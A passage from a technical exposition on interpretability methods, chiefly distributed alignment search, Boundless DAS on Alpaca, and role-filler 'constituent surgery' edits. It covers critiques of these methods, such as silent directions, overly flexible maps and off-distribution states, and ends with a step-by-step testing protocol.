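where $\hat{y}(h')$ is the network's output after the swap and $y^*$ is the output of the hypothesized algorithm when its variable takes the source's value. The cross-entropy CE is small when the network assigns a high probability to $y^*$. Gradient descent adjusts only $U$ and leaves the network's weights alone. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

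Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on two tasks. In the first, a small ReLU network receives four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. In the second, the language model BERT decides whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". A negation reverses the answer.

| Task and hypothesized variables | Learned rotation | Nearest neuron-aligned swap |
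|---|---|---|
| Equality: both relations | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Equality: first relation only | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Equality: identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Sentences: negation and word relation | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Sentences: word relation only | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The equality results are for the first layer and the sentence results for BERT's ninth. They are the best of several subspace sizes and three runs, measured on the pairs used to train the rotation, so they are optimistic. The neuron-aligned scores, on the other hand, underestimate what neurons can do. Geiger and colleagues took the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation, which need not be the best one. They also searched directly for groups of neurons but considered only groups of neighbours, and for the two equality relations this search found nothing better than 0.60. (The published results of this search are identical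 for the two tasks, down to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.)

A perfect score doesn't prove that the network stores the hypothesized variable itself. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside BERT's subspace for the word relation and found that the subspace split into parts for the individual words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same test on the equality network's subspace for "w = x" gave only 0.51, about chance, so that network had apparently computed the relation and no longer kept the objects there.

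### Finding variables in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended DAS to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. It starts with a soft boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates and gradually sharpens it. The task was to say "yes" only if a price lies between two given amounts, which Alpaca did correctly 85 percent of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that would solve the task.

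| Variable in the hypothesized algorithm | Learned rotation, best accuracy | Random rotation, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Price is above the lower limit; price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The random rotations provide a baseline for the last two rows. Swapping arbitrary directions already gives an accuracy of about 0.60, because the predicted output is often the same as the original one, so 0.72 is only about 0.12 better. For the algorithm with two comparisons, replacing the learned rotation with a random one at a central layer lowered the accuracy from 0.83 to 0.53.

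Still, a random rotation is a weak control. The learned variables each took up 5 to 10 percent of the 4,096 dimensions. A random subspace of $k$ dimensions out of $N$ contains on average only $k/N$ of the squared distance between two states, so swapping it barely changes the state. The random rotation is also not fitted to the task, whereas the learned rotation is an orthogonal matrix with about 8.4 million free parameters. The control rules out that any subspace would work, but not that the search created the effect.

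Wu and colleagues addressed the second possibility by running the same search on a randomly initialized model of the same architecture. Its accuracy reached 69 percent in places, close to the 66 percent achieved by always giving the most frequent answer. The search had found directions that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and it could equally find directions that pushed the output towards "dog" or "give". When they changed the inputs or instructions, the random model's accuracy fell to zero.

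Alpaca's rotations still worked after such changes. One trained on prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars reached an accuracy of 0.95 for prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Another reached 0.83 when the prompt began with irrelevant text, and it also worked when the model had to answer "True" or "False". This transfer is better evidence that Alpaca makes the two comparisons than the original score of 0.86, because we would not expect a rotation that merely exploits the training examples to work on different ones.

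Later benchmarks compare methods on the same tasks. RAVEL (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country of a city, while leaving its other attributes intact. A version of DAS trained to do both did best. In *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), Mueller and colleagues also found that DAS was the best method for locating variables, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. Both results favour learned rotations, though DAS has an advantage because it trains on examples of the interventions that the benchmarks score.

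### Editing by role and filler

If a state is a tensor product representation, a sum of role-filler pairs, then subtracting one pair and adding another should change exactly one value. This prediction can be tested without training an intervention. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), Soulos and colleagues introduced such edits in 2020 as "constituent surgery". They edited the hidden states of a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a task that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The network's actions changed as the role-filler analysis predicted.

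McCoy and colleagues first fit role vectors, filler vectors and a linear map $W$ to a network's hidden states, using a method called DISCOVER. To replace Z with U in third place in a list of letters, they then compute

$$h' = h - W(r_3 \otimes f_Z) + W(r_3 \otimes f_U).$$

DAS uses gradient descent to train its rotation to make swaps succeed, whereas DISCOVER's fit only has to reproduce the hidden states. DISCOVER's edits can therefore fail even when the fit is good, so a successful edit is more informative than a successful swap in DAS. The edits also need no source input, but the researcher has to know the current value to subtract it.

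McCoy and colleagues tested the method on networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. Edits had near-perfect accuracy for all three tasks in multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers that had to compress the whole list into one vector. They left ordinary transformers out of this test because each vector seemed to hold only one letter, so an edit would have replaced the entire vector.

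They also edited the hidden state at the full stop after a sentence or list in seven language models, to replace one word with another. Accuracy was high here too, but a separately trained decoder read the edited states, so the result shows that the decoder relies on the role-filler structure, but not that the language models do.

The experiments on GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model with about 20 billion parameters, avoid this problem because the model itself produces the answer. Accuracy averaged 0.903 across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

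| Task | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Change a number | 0.978 |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Code | Change an element of a list | 0.99 |
| Code | Change which function runs | 0.95 |
| Code | Move a letter to another list | 0.950 |
| Changing a sentence's tense | Move an adjective | 0.980 |
| Changing a sentence's tense | Move a prepositional phrase | 0.892 |
| Changing a sentence's tense | Move a relative clause | 0.958 |

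Most of these examples are above the average, so the other types must do somewhat worse. To change one word, McCoy and colleagues altered its trace at every layer, in every later token that should contain it. The edits' success therefore shows that the model responds to the code at some layer, but not which one. When the researchers edited only the word's own token, changes of filler still worked almost as well, but changes of role became much less reliable.

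An edit that appears to change a word's grammatical role might only be changing its position in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two positions but different grammatical roles. If only position mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable. Edits applied to the sentence type they were made for succeeded at least 94 percent of the time. Edits applied to the other type almost always failed when the sentences contained prepositional phrases. With relative clauses, however, mismatched edits still succeeded up to 61 percent of the time, so some of those edits seem to rely partly on position.

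Constituent surgery can test whether the code has the tensor product form, which the Gram matrix of complete states can't. In a tensor product code, the vectors for C in other places and for other letters in third place determine the vector for "C in third place", whereas in an arbitrary rotation of a local code they have no particular relation to it. McCoy and colleagues withheld some letter-position pairs during the fit, then used the fitted vectors to build states that contained them. Almost all the letter networks gave the right output from these states at a rate well above chance, which is $1/n!$ for $n$ withheld pairs. Only the ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters did not show this clearly. Surgery doesn't test whether the code is orthogonal, because $W$ can be any linear map, and adding and subtracting vectors works just as well when they aren't orthogonal.

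### Directions that are normally silent

Makelov, Lange and colleagues objected in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, that a swap can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Two neurons are enough to show how. Suppose that neuron 1 is −1 or 1 depending on x, but no later weight reads it. Neuron 2 is 0 for every input, but later weights would respond if it were active. Swapping either neuron has no effect on the output. A swap along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) does have one. With the base (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0), it gives

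$$(-1,\ 0) + (1,\ 1) = (0,\ 1).$$

The difference in neuron 1 has activated neuron 2, and the output now follows x. DAS would readily select this direction because its objective rewards any swap that has the predicted effect.

This problem is most likely among the inner neurons of an MLP. There are often four times as many of these neurons as residual stream dimensions, so the null space of the output matrix has at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron space. One can check for the problem by splitting the learned direction into a part in the null space of the next weights and a part orthogonal to it, then swapping along the orthogonal part alone. In the example, that part is neuron 2, and swapping it has no effect.

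In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and others argued that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the subspaces. The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but the two-neuron example remains valid. To tell whether a learned subspace relies on a silent direction, one has to examine that subspace. A failed split test casts doubt on the subspace but does not rule it out, because a distributed variable can legitimately extend into directions that one matrix ignores.

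### Maps that are too flexible

DAS could replace the rotation with any invertible map, since the researcher only needs to be able to undo it after the swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that the test becomes uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm that solves the task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof's main further assumptions are that different inputs always have different hidden states and that every layer has some state for each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then act as a lookup table of the answers, assigning coordinates to each state so that every swap leads to a state with the required output.

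Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that gradient descent can find such maps in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. The main test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". With nonlinear maps, they reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialized language models. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of orthogonal maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

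Nonlinear maps also hid differences between layers. In the equality task, orthogonal maps worked well in the first layer and failed in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but with a nonlinear map all layers looked equally good.

These results are a reason to restrict the map, but Sutter and colleagues say that there is no general justification for restricting it to linear maps. Networks might store some variables nonlinearly, and a test limited to rotations would miss them. This dilemma doesn't arise for the codes discussed here, because the hypothesis is that a rotation separates the variables. A success that requires a nonlinear map is therefore no evidence for it.

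An orthogonal map can still overfit. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks with 16 input dimensions. It did no better than chance when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, even orthogonal maps occasionally exceeded the network's own accuracy.

Testing on new examples helps expose overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map failed on the test sentences.

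### States that never occur

An interchange intervention can also produce a hidden state that no real input would cause, such as (0, 1) in the two-neuron example. The network's response to such a state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. After a ReLU layer, a rotated swap can produce negative activities, which the layer never outputs.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues show that common interventions often move states away from their natural distribution. They distinguish harmless shifts, in directions that don't affect behaviour, from shifts that activate otherwise inactive pathways. So an unusual state is not by itself a reason to discard the result.

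For an exact orthonormal code, the hypothesis predicts that swapping values produces states within the network's natural distribution, provided all combinations of values occur in the data. For example, swapping x between the states for (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives the states for (2, 1) and (1, 2), which the network also produces on its own. If x and y were always equal in the data, the same swap would create states outside that distribution. When all combinations do occur, researchers can compare each swapped state with natural states that have the predicted values. The swapped state should be no farther from them than they typically are from one another.

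### A protocol

The following procedure combines these checks for one variable x at one layer.

1. Choose base-source pairs for which the hypothesis often predicts a changed output. Include pairs in which x differs but the output should stay the same, and calculate the score of a constant answer.
2. Fix the number of coordinates $k$ and use it in every condition. An orthonormal code for $d$ values needs $d$ coordinates, or $d-1$ if x always has a value.
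3. Swap the best set of $k$ neurons, then the best set of $k$ randomly rotated axes, then $k$ directions from a learned rotation.
4. Repeat the test on new inputs and on combinations of values that the search has not seen.
5. Run the whole search again on an untrained copy of the network.
6. For the learned rotation, measure how far the swapped states lie from natural ones, and repeat the swap without the part that the next weights ignore.

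In the fourth step, a test on values of x that were left out of training can fail even if the hypothesis is right. If the rotation is learned without value 3 of an orthonormal code, nothing in the training leads it to include that value's direction in the subspace for x. If the code places weekdays on a circle, however, five of them determine the plane that contains the other two. Success with unseen values therefore suggests overlapping patterns, or a search that assumed the tensor product form from the start. Unseen combinations of familiar values, such as a familiar x with a familiar y, are a fairer test of an orthonormal code.

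| Neurons | Random axes | Learned rotation | Untrained copy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | Low | The network uses x, and x has its own register |
| Low | Low | High | Low | The network uses x, in a code spread over shared neurons |
| Low | Low | High on training pairs only | Any | The rotation fits the examples, not the variable |
| Low | Low | High | High | The search can produce the effect by itself |
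| High | High | High | Any | The swap replaces too much of the state, or the output rarely changes |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | No evidence for x at this layer |

"High" and "low" are relative to the score of a constant answer. A result in the last row doesn't prove that x is absent, because the network may use x at another layer, gradient descent may have missed the right rotation, or the code may be nonlinear.

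The first row doesn't distinguish a fully local code from a semi-local one, because both have registers, but swapping a single neuron can. Suppose x has value 1 in the base and value 2 in the source. In the local code, copying only neuron 1 from the source turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), which leaves x without a value. In the semi-local code, the same swap turns (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.8). The result has a dot product of 0.16 with the pattern for value 1 and 1.12 with the pattern for value 2, so the network reads x as 2.
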